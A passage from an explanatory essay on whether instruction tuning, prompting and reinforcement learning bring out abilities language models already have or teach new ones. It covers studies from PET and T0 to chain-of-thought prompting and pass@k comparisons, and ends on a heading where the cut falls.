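and training adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable. Schick and Schütze wrote several patterns for most of the tests and trained three copies of ALBERT on each. The trained copies together labelled up to 20,000 further items that had no answers attached, and a final classifier learned from those labels. In a second version, the copies also trained on one another's most confident labels. All this took several hours on one graphics processor, a negligible amount of computing beside pretraining.

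ALBERT averaged 74.0 on SuperGLUE, or 75.4 with the second version, and GPT-3 averaged 71.8. Both were far below the 89.3 of the best model trained on the full sets of labelled data. The GPT-3 model closest to ALBERT in size, with 350 million parameters, trailed ALBERT by 18 points on the development set.

Schick and Schütze's comparisons on three of the eight tests suggest that most of ALBERT's gain came from ability it already had. ALBERT averaged 38.5 with the patterns but no labelled examples, 43.0 with the 32 examples but no patterns (ordinary fine-tuning), and 66.6 with both. The examples alone evidently hold too little information to teach the tasks. They became useful once the patterns tied each label to a word whose meaning ALBERT knew from pretraining.

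The same 32 examples also worked much better as training data than as a prompt. ALBERT cannot read a prompt that long, so Schick and Schütze compared the two uses on XLNet, another pretrained model. On CB, a test of whether a speaker is committed to a claim, XLNet got 56.3% right with the examples in its prompt and 88.7% after pattern-based training on them. A poor few-shot score therefore doesn't show that a small model lacks an ability.

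How much ability the training brought out depended heavily on the pretrained model. On the same three tests, with somewhat different patterns, ALBERT averaged 71.8 and a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only 52.0, although GPT-2 is larger and saw the same labelled examples. None of the models did well on WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The tuned ALBERT scored 50.7%, no better than GPT-3 or random guessing.

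### T0 and the tasks left out of its training

ALBERT was trained separately for each test. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks would help a model with tasks left out of the training. Their model, T0, has 11 billion parameters and starts from T5, which was pretrained on over a trillion tokens of web text. They rewrote 39 existing datasets as plain English requests, with about eight wordings for each, covering tasks such as answering questions, summarising articles and spotting paraphrases. For the test, they held back every dataset for four kinds of task, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

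One tuning run took 27 hours on Google's specialised chips. T5's original pretraining took 528 hours on a system twice the size, so the tuning used about 2.6% as much machine time.

When neither model had examples in the prompt, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the 11 held-out datasets. But GPT-3 is a weak baseline without examples. Sanh and colleagues gave it ten wordings of RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 58.8% with the wording from the GPT-3 paper and a median of 53%, close to chance, with the other nine.

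The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the held-out tests and adds a stronger baseline, GPT-3 with 32 examples in its prompt. The scores for T5 and T0 are medians over several prompt wordings, with no examples.

| Test | T5 before tuning, 11 billion | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion | GPT-3 with 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 | 72.9 |
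| CB (is the speaker committed to a claim?) | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| WSC (what does the pronoun refer to?) | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 75.0 |
| WiC (does the word keep its meaning?) | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 |

GPT-3 with examples beats T0 on three of the five tests, though only narrowly on CB and COPA. Tuning helped T0 about as much as 32 examples helped GPT-3. This is remarkable for a model a sixteenth of the size, especially since it scored close to chance on most of these tests before tuning.

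The gains did not extend to LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage. T0 got 18.7% right, and the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model got 72.5%. Sanh and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had an unfair advantage, because its training text included many of the test passages. Even so, GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word in ordinary prose, and T0's tuning did little to improve that ability.

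### What people preferred about InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to do what users ask. They called the results InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the GPT-3 models on these answers. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers from best to worst, and the researchers trained a separate model with 6 billion parameters to predict the rankings. Finally, the GPT-3 models answered 31,000 prompts, and the researchers adjusted their weights to raise the scores the separate model gave those answers. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

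The last stage of tuning the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second.) Tuning the 175-billion-parameter model only on the written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days.

Contractors then compared the models' answers to requests from OpenAI customers whose prompts had not been used in training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions.

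One of the paper's examples helps explain the preference. Asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as if continuing an exam paper. InstructGPT explained what the list was for, though not quite correctly. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 does answer this question about half of the time, so it already had the ability before the tuning, and the tuning made it use that ability more reliably.

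Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest plain GPT-3 model 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. If preferences combine as chess ratings do, prompted GPT-3 would beat plain GPT-3 about 70% of the time, and the prompt would close about half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The prompt was the best that two of the researchers found after searching for only an hour each.

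More than half of the customers' requests were for free writing or brainstorming, where a fluent and relevant answer can please a reader without drawing on much knowledge. On tests with fixed answers, the small InstructGPT still performed like a small model. The table gives the results from Ouyang and colleagues, all with examples in the prompt except in the first row. Translation is scored in BLEU, reading in F1, and the rest as percentages correct.

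| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, no examples | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 84.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| Reading with unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
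| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

Instruction tuning left the small model's performance about the same or slightly worse, except on sentiment with no examples, where it gained 22 points and ended close to the untuned model's score with 15 examples. Tuning replaced the examples but added nothing beyond them, as one would expect if both only specify the task.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) found the same limit on a small editing task, in which a model had to use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time and the small InstructGPT 2.5%, against 1.1% for an untuned model of the same size. Tuning didn't help the largest model with this task either, since its score was 35.6%. (The paper puts Babbage and Curie at about 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, each smaller than Reynolds and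 McDonell had inferred for their translation experiment.)

Contractors' preferences are still evidence of usefulness. A model that answers the question is more useful than one that writes further questions, regardless of what either has learned. But the headline comparison shows only that the 1.3-billion-parameter model was better at acting as an assistant. It does not show that tuning makes up for a hundredfold difference in size.

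### A thousand examples, or three

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, tuning should not take much data.

They tested it by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Each GPT-3 model was pretrained on 400,000 times as much text. Most of the examples were highly rated answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, how-to articles from wikiHow and stories from Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves in the voice of a helpful assistant. They used no reinforcement learning and no human rankings.

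Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged its answers as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. Adding more examples of the same kind helped little, but more varied prompts and better answers did help.

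LIMA could handle some tasks unlike any in its 1,000 fine-tuning examples. None of the examples was a conversation, yet LIMA could hold a coherent one, and adding 30 sample conversations greatly improved its dialogue. Zhou and colleagues also graded its answers to 20 requests unlike anything in the fine-tuning set, and 80% met the request, compared with 88% in a more typical sample of 50. Twenty answers is a small sample, but 1,000 examples can hardly have taught LIMA to write about everything it was asked.

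The experiment supports the hypothesis's claim about style better than its claim about capabilities. Crowd workers chose the answer they liked better, and LIMA's training examples had been selected and edited to be likeable. A test of mathematics or programming might have shown a larger gap between LIMA and models with heavier tuning. The comparison with GPT-4 also mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of a different pretrained model.

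Tuning may not even be necessary for the style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) left the weights of base models unchanged and put a system prompt (general instructions) and a few carefully written examples before each request. The method, called URIAL, needs as few as three examples and uses the same ones for every request. On two strong base models, Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it outperformed versions of the models tuned on written answers, or on written answers and human feedback.

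As with GPT-3's trivia answers, the knowledge in URIAL's answers must have come from pretraining. The three examples can only have shown the model which kind of text to produce, out of the many it already could. Since URIAL behaved much like a tuned model, tuning must do largely the same thing. OpenAI's 2022 few-shot prompt for GPT-3 used the same idea but did much worse than tuning. The two studies used different base models and different prompts, so either could explain why URIAL did better.

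### What the tuning data can teach

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts. It reasons that the training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

InstructGPT's tuning plausibly elicited abilities GPT-3 already had, but the small amount of training is poor evidence for this, because a little training can teach specific things. For example, fine-tuning on modest numbers of sentence pairs improved translation for Kalamang and Efik, probably because the pairs contained words the models lacked. Whether tuning taught a model something new depends on what was in the tuning data.

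InstructGPT's behaviour on requests unlike most of its tuning data is better evidence for OpenAI's view. More than 96% of that data was in English, and code was rare, but the largest model could often follow requests in French and explain programs. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 could do these things too, with more careful prompting. A few examples in English cannot teach a model French, so the tuning taught it to follow requests, and this carried over to French and code.

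T0's results are harder to explain as pure elicitation, because Sanh and colleagues found that more varied training raised its scores. If tuning only showed a model that it should answer the question, widening a modest set of tasks should add little. With one wording for each training dataset, T0 scored 50.9% on CB, and with eight it scored 78.6%. Going from 39 datasets to 55 raised the score on all five tests of whether one sentence follows from another, for example from 81.2% to 84.8% on RTE. The paper's text describes a rise at each step, but its table shows a version with 49 datasets falling to 65.0% on RTE.

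Part of the gain may have come from training tasks that resemble the held-out ones. Spotting paraphrases resembles judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Sanh and colleagues concede that some question-answering datasets may implicitly include such judgments. They argue that the overlap is small, partly because earlier work found that training on paraphrases beforehand made a model worse at RTE. But T0 may still have learned a general skill of comparing sentences that T5 had only in part.

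When the researchers added a held-out test to the training mixture, the score on it rose much further, from 57.2% to 70.0% on WiC and from 33.7% to 85.8% on HellaSwag. Much of the HellaSwag gain was possible without this extra training, since removing the instruction from the prompt had already raised T0 to 57.9%. The task amounts to finishing a passage, and the instruction interfered with that. No similar prompt change is known to help on WiC, where the gain over the untuned model's 50% looks like a newly learned ability, though thousands of labelled examples could also have strengthened a weak existing one.

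### Why tuning hurt a small model

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021), published a month before T0, introduced FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model tuned on more than 60 datasets written as instructions. When neither model was given examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On six of them, it also beat GPT-3 when only GPT-3 was given examples. Wei and colleagues list model size, the number of datasets and natural-language instructions as key to the result. When they tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, its performance on held-out tasks went down.

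This result seems to suit the elicitation view. A large model has general abilities that instructions can bring out. A small one has fewer, and the training may use up its capacity on the particular tasks in the mixture. But tuning helped T0 at both 11 billion and 3 billion parameters, which contradicts the simple version of the claim. Sanh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. T5 was pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text, which often prepares a model better for further training than predicting the next word does, and T0's prompts were more varied than FLAN's. The size at which tuning starts to help therefore depends on how the model was pretrained and tuned.

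Size still mattered within the T0 family. On the hardest round of ANLI, where guessing gives 33%, T5 scored 33.8% before tuning, the 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 33.3% and the 11-billion-parameter T0 scored 42.4%. The smaller model gained nothing from the same training data. It did improve on RTE, an easier test of the same skill, where it reached 64.1%. So the same instruction tuning can improve a model on the easy version of a task and leave it at chance on the hard version, where the model probably has no ability yet for the tuning to elicit.

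InstructGPT shows that the effects of training details can easily look like effects of size. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, tuning raised the share of true answers from 28.4% to 71.2% in the largest model and lowered it from 31.2% to 29.7% in the smallest. But Ouyang and colleagues had mixed extra pretraining text into the tuning to protect other skills, and in a version without that text the smallest model rose to 54.6%. The small model could learn to avoid the misconceptions, or at least to hedge, depending on how it was trained.

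These tuned models all date from 2023 or earlier and were lightly tuned by 2026 standards. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems with checkable answers. This takes far more computing than tuning on LIMA's thousand examples, and it rewards correct solutions, whereas InstructGPT's training rewarded answers people liked. The finding that tuning mostly changes style therefore can't be applied to current models without new evidence. It should hold best for the part of their training that still resembles LIMA's, such as learning to answer in a particular tone or format.

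## Step-by-step reasoning in models that were already trained

In 2022, two groups raised language models' scores on arithmetic word problems severalfold by changing only the prompt. One added worked solutions to the examples in the prompt, and the other added a single sentence after the question. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models reason at length without such prompts. This training changes the weights, so researchers disagree about whether it adds reasoning ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

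### Worked solutions as examples

An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs each question with only its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a short solution, which they called a chain of thought, between the question and the answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. Where the ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, theirs first includes the steps: two cans of three make six balls, and five plus six is 11. They wrote eight such examples and used them for four of their five arithmetic tests.

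One of the tests, GSM8K, consists of multi-step school-level word problems. The largest PaLM model scored 17.9% with ordinary examples and 56.9% with examples that included worked solutions. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and a version of Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%.

Eight problems about things like tennis balls contain very little arithmetic for a model to learn. The gain also didn't depend on one person's way of explaining. On LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solutions by two other authors, a terser set, and solutions crowd workers had written for GSM8K all beat ordinary examples by a wide margin.

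Wei and colleagues also tried three prompts that each kept only part of the method. In the first, the model wrote just an equation before its answer, which helped little on GSM8K. In the second, it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, to test whether extra computation was enough. In the third, it gave its reasoning after the answer. Neither of these last two prompts did better than ordinary examples. The model evidently has to use the steps it writes. Each step becomes part of its input, so it can work through a problem in pieces when it cannot solve it in one go.

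### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. They then fed the text back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a number they could score.

Adding the sentence raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier problems that need more than one operation. With eight worked solutions, the model scored 48.7% and 93.0%. On both tests, the sentence alone, which contains no arithmetic, therefore produced about four fifths of the gain from worked solutions.

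The exact words mattered less than whether they prompted a solution. Of 16 phrases tried on MultiArith, "First," scored 77.3%, "Let's think" 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." 18.8%, about the same as using no phrase. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell had suggested splitting a problem into steps, but they did not measure the effect. No one reported how well the method worked until more than a year later, when Kojima and colleagues tested Reynolds and McDonell's sentence and it scored 72.2%.

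The sentence helps on problems that take several steps. It barely changed scores on one-step problems, and on one test of common sense the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

The original GPT-3 provides the most direct evidence of unused ability, because its weights date from 2020. On MultiArith, the 175-billion-parameter version scored 3.3% with the question alone, 8.1% with eight ordinary examples, 19.0% with the added sentence and 44.3% with eight worked solutions. With ordinary examples, the method Brown and colleagues had used to introduce GPT-3, the model seemed almost unable to do these problems, although it could solve nearly half of them. Better prompting does not account for everything, since text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further on later data, reached 93.0% with the same worked solutions.

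### Small models in 2022 and afterwards

The smaller models gained little or nothing. The table gives GSM8K scores in percent. The first two score columns come from Kojima and colleagues and the last two from Wei and colleagues.

| Model | Question alone | With the sentence | Ordinary examples | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 7.0 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
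| PaLM, 540 billion | 12.5 | 43.0 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10.4 | 40.7 | 15.6 | 46.9 |

OpenAI's smaller instruction-tuned models did worse when prompted with worked solutions than with ordinary examples. Accuracy fell from 4.0% to 2.4% for the model that Wei and colleagues assumed had 6.7 billion parameters. They found that small models wrote fluent but illogical solutions and often didn't reach a final answer. Larger models also made mistakes. Asked how many six-inch pieces a four-foot wire makes, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied four by six and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted the feet to inches first and got eight.

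Wei and colleagues concluded that worked solutions help only at around 100 billion parameters. But in their own results, worked solutions tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 55.1% to 75.2% on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The 62-billion-parameter model also gained far more from worked solutions than from a sentence that only invited it to reason, perhaps because the solutions gave it a pattern to follow.

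In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed step-by-step prompting among the techniques that start to work only above a certain model size. But they warned that the size needed for an ability is not fixed, and that models trained on better data might need fewer parameters.

Results from later small models support the warning. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tested Mistral 7B, an open 2023 model with about seven billion parameters. It scored 9.9% on GSM8K with the question alone and 17.5% with an instruction to reason step by step, more than the 10.5% that a PaLM model almost nine times its size had reached. When they sampled ten solutions and took the most common answer, it scored 39.4%. The instruction-tuned version scored 31.2% with the question alone.

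No prompt tried in 2022 got models of this size to do much arithmetic reasoning. They may have had the ability without using it, but the simpler explanation is that they lacked it and that better training gave it to their successors. Step-by-step reasoning therefore looks mostly acquired in small models, whereas GPT-3 already had the ability and a suitable prompt elicited it.

### Reasoning behind other first words

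In their main experiment, Wang and Zhou gave each model a question with no special prompt and changed how the software chose the first token of the response. Software that always takes the most probable token tends to get a direct answer, because the model is most likely to start with one. Wang and Zhou instead tried each of the ten most probable first tokens, then let the model continue by taking the most probable token each time.

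One problem is to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of the full price. When Google's PaLM 2 Large started with its most probable first token, it answered $60. Starting instead with the tenth most probable token, it wrote "We can calculate the price", worked through the sum and got the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten answers without knowing the right one, Wang and Zhou measured how sure the model was when it wrote the answer:

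    confidence = average, over the tokens of the answer, of (p_1 − p_2)

Here p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at that point. For the glasses problem, the worked solution had a confidence of 0.994 and the direct answer 0.029. In the first 100 GSM8K problems, 88% of the most confident continuations contained step-by-step reasoning.

Picking the most confident continuation raised PaLM 2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of its instruction-tuned version. Mistral 7B rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. The selection uses no solved examples, so it cannot pick up answers from them as the searched prompts for BERT could. Voting over ten random samples gave PaLM 2 Large only 40.6%, because nearly all of the samples began with a direct answer.

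The method improved accuracy less on unfamiliar problems. PaLM 2 Large had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had either flipped it or left it alone. With two people, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%, but with four it rose only from 48% to 55%. The model often set out the right steps and then lost track of the coin. Wang and Zhou argue that on such artificial tasks, worked solutions do teach the model something, such as to record the state after every step. On school arithmetic, worked solutions mostly bring out solutions the model would already write if it began differently.

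### One success in k attempts

Once a model gets ten attempts at a problem, one has to decide what counts as being able to solve it. A common measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

    pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gets a problem right 5% of the time has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. Someone who guesses blindly among four options is right 25% of the time, so their pass@10 is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%, even though they have no ability to solve the problem.

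Even where no guessing is involved, the measure may count an ability that can't be used in practice. A person who asks the first model a question once gets a wrong answer 95% of the time. Asking 100 times produces about five right answers, with no way to tell them from the 95 wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help if a particular wrong answer comes up more often than the right one. The ability becomes usable only with some way of checking answers, such as running a program against tests. The 52.6% estimate for BERT's facts has the same weakness, because it was based on the best of many prompts.

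pass@k is still informative when one compares two models at the same k. If training only makes a model more reliable, the trained model should do better at k = 1 and the advantage should vanish as k grows. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the original fails however often it tries.

### Base models against their trained versions

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make correct solutions more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

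In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives its percentage scores on 821 similar held-out problems from Omni-MATH and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
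| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model is at least as good, except on MATH500 after 150 training steps. On AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 questions, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write.

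The formula helps explain why. In these runs the model wrote eight solutions per problem. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight is correct is about 8%, and if it never solves the problem, there is nothing to reward. So this kind of training works mostly on problems the base model already solves fairly often.

Part of the single-attempt gain probably doesn't reflect better reasoning. Yue and colleagues gave the base model no examples, and note that it often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. A few examples in the prompt might have produced some of the 40-point gain on MATH500.

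The large-k scores have the opposite problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. They could judge six such AIME problems for the base model, and five had at least one sound solution. This supports their view that the base model does more than guess, but six problems is a very small sample.

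The paper prints two base-model solutions as correct, and one of them shows how hard it is to judge whether a solution is correct. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model wrote 1,924 where the sum is 2,024, and 805 where it is 905. The two mistakes cancelled, and the model reached the right answer, 73. Its equation was sound, so the answer was not just luck, but a teacher would hardly call the solution correct.

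Yue and colleagues also found that one kind of training, distillation, did raise scores at every k. DeepSeek had distilled its much stronger model R1 into a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by training the smaller model on long solutions written by R1. The resulting model solved more problems than its base with few attempts and with many, so the measure can detect added ability. The gain makes sense because R1's solutions contain material the weaker model would not have produced.

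### Longer and better-chosen training

The narrowing in the table could be an effect of the small training set. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the 2,000 training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the held-back problems, so most of the later improvement did not carry over to new problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

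Others say that reinforcement learning can add new reasoning ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum that takes account of the limits of what the model can solve often improves scores, whether the model gets few or many attempts at each problem. Standard training is less stable at 256 attempts. Some of this evidence comes from AIME, where one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points, so modest differences there mean little. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests a compromise in which reinforcement learning makes the model better at choosing among solutions to problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the edge of its ability.

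*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both elicitation and acquisition. It took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and let the original model try each one 64 times. The original model solved 23.5% of them per attempt on average, 60% within four attempts and all 29 within 64, so on these problems the training made an existing ability more reliable. In a separate run, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the marking ignored formatting. The study calls this a modest genuine gain in reasoning. That may be right, but single-attempt accuracy could also have risen because the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

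Other results from 2026 mostly favour the view that reinforcement learning elicits existing abilities. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for factual questions. Trained models did much better with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The study suggests that training brings out facts the model had stored but rarely stated. However, some correct answers in 256 attempts will be lucky guesses, for example when the question asks for a city.

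*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) adds a third possibility, that the trained model finishes its solutions within the length limit. Evaluators mark an unfinished solution wrong, so a model that learns to finish sooner gains points without reasoning any better. The study counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. This removes the effect of the limit, but a base model that solves a problem 5% of the time would still fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, so the test would count some old abilities as new.

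Some of the training's effect seems to occur at the very start of an answer, as Wang and Zhou's results would suggest. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. It also cites work in which models trained to reason mainly learned when to use habits that base models already had, such as checking their work.

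These experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. They are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, whose developers train them far longer and rarely release the base versions for comparison.

Long tasks also make it hard to tell a more reliable ability from a new one. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, the model completes the task 37% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would almost certainly fail the whole task in all 256 attempts, so the trained model's success would look like a new ability under pass@256.

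## Separating better prompting from better models in a jump in scores

When a new model scores far above its predecessor, the testers have often changed something besides the model, such as the prompt, the number of attempts or the software that runs the test. Working out how much of the gain comes from the model requires a way to measure the gain and divide it between the model and the other changes.

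### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts, a research group, has collected cases of abrupt technological progress to judge whether AI might advance in the same way. It explains its measure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers work out how many years the latest gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, then subtract the years that actually passed:

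    discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since last value

AI Impacts gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes jumps of at least ten years as substantial and jumps of at least 100 years as large. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports ten events that clearly gained more than 100 years on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less clear cases. The researchers were looking for jumps, so these counts do not show how common jumps are.

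The calculation needs at least two earlier data points, because one point isn't enough to calculate a rate. The researchers also have to judge whether the earlier points follow a straight line or an exponential curve. They call a discontinuity robust only if it departs from an established trend, since a new point will often miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

Whether GPT-3 was a jump depends on the comparison. On Romanian to English translation, it scored 39.5 BLEU, just short of the 39.9 that Brown and colleagues list as the best earlier result. It beat the record on TriviaQA by about three points and raised the record on LAMBADA from 68.0% to 86.4%. Compared only with earlier models that were not fine-tuned for the task, GPT-3 was far ahead on all three, but there were too few such models to establish a trend.

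AI Impacts records the best known value at each date, however people achieved it, so it doesn't separate better models from better methods. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples. The model with a plain prompt accounts for about eight points of the 18-point jump, and the fill-in-the-blank examples account for the other ten.

### Dividing GPT-3's gains

The LAMBADA gain is easy to split between model and prompt because the split can be done in only one order. Nobody reported how the previous record holder would have done with the new prompt, so the model has to change first. With the GPT-3 family, one can change either first.

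Suppose a tester starts with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and no examples, and ends with the 175-billion-parameter model and 64 examples. On TriviaQA, the score rises from 19.7% to 71.2%, a gain of 51.5 points. The two orders pass through different scores on the way:

    model first:     19.7 → 64.3 → 71.2    examples add  6.9 points, 13% of the gain
    examples first:  19.7 → 32.1 → 71.2    examples add 12.4 points, 24% of the gain

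On Romanian to English, the total gain is 36.35 BLEU:

    model first:     3.15 → 19.9 → 39.5    examples add 19.6 points, 54% of the gain
    examples first:  3.15 → 29.2 → 39.5    examples add 26.05 points, 72% of the gain

Both orders are arithmetically correct. Changing the model first measures how many points examples add for the large model, and changing the prompt first measures how many they add for the small one. Examples would get the same share of the jump in both orders only if they added the same number of points at both sizes. On these two tasks they add less for the large model, because it can already do more of the task without them. The larger model and the examples partly substitute for each other, so each gets less credit when it is changed second than when it is changed first.

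On other tasks, model size and examples reinforce each other. The table shows the share of the total gain between the same two models that is attributed to the examples, depending on whether they are added before or after the increase in size.

| Task | Total gain | Share of examples, model changed first | Share of examples, prompt changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51.5 | 13% | 24% |
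| Romanian to English | 36.4 | 54% | 72% |
| WebQuestions | 36.9 | 74% | 41% |
| Symbol insertion | 67.2 | 88% | 6% |

Removing stray symbols from a word is the extreme case. The small model with 100 examples gets 4.2% right and the large model with none gets 8.3%, but the large model with 100 examples gets 67.2%. Most of the gain appears only when both the model and the prompt change, so it can't be credited to either alone. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made would give the examples 47% of the credit, but that figure doesn't describe their effect on either model.

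Methods that only work above a certain model size produce the same pattern. In their 2022 survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues describe a case where researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps of long additions. On eight-digit sums, this helped only models with about 40 million parameters or more. Someone who tried the method on a smaller model would have concluded that it was useless, and would later have attributed the improvement entirely to the larger model.

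The shares also depend on the starting prompt, because a poor one makes almost any new method look powerful. OpenAI's Romanian prompts without examples used a badly worded question, so the 54% and 72% partly measure the change in wording.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

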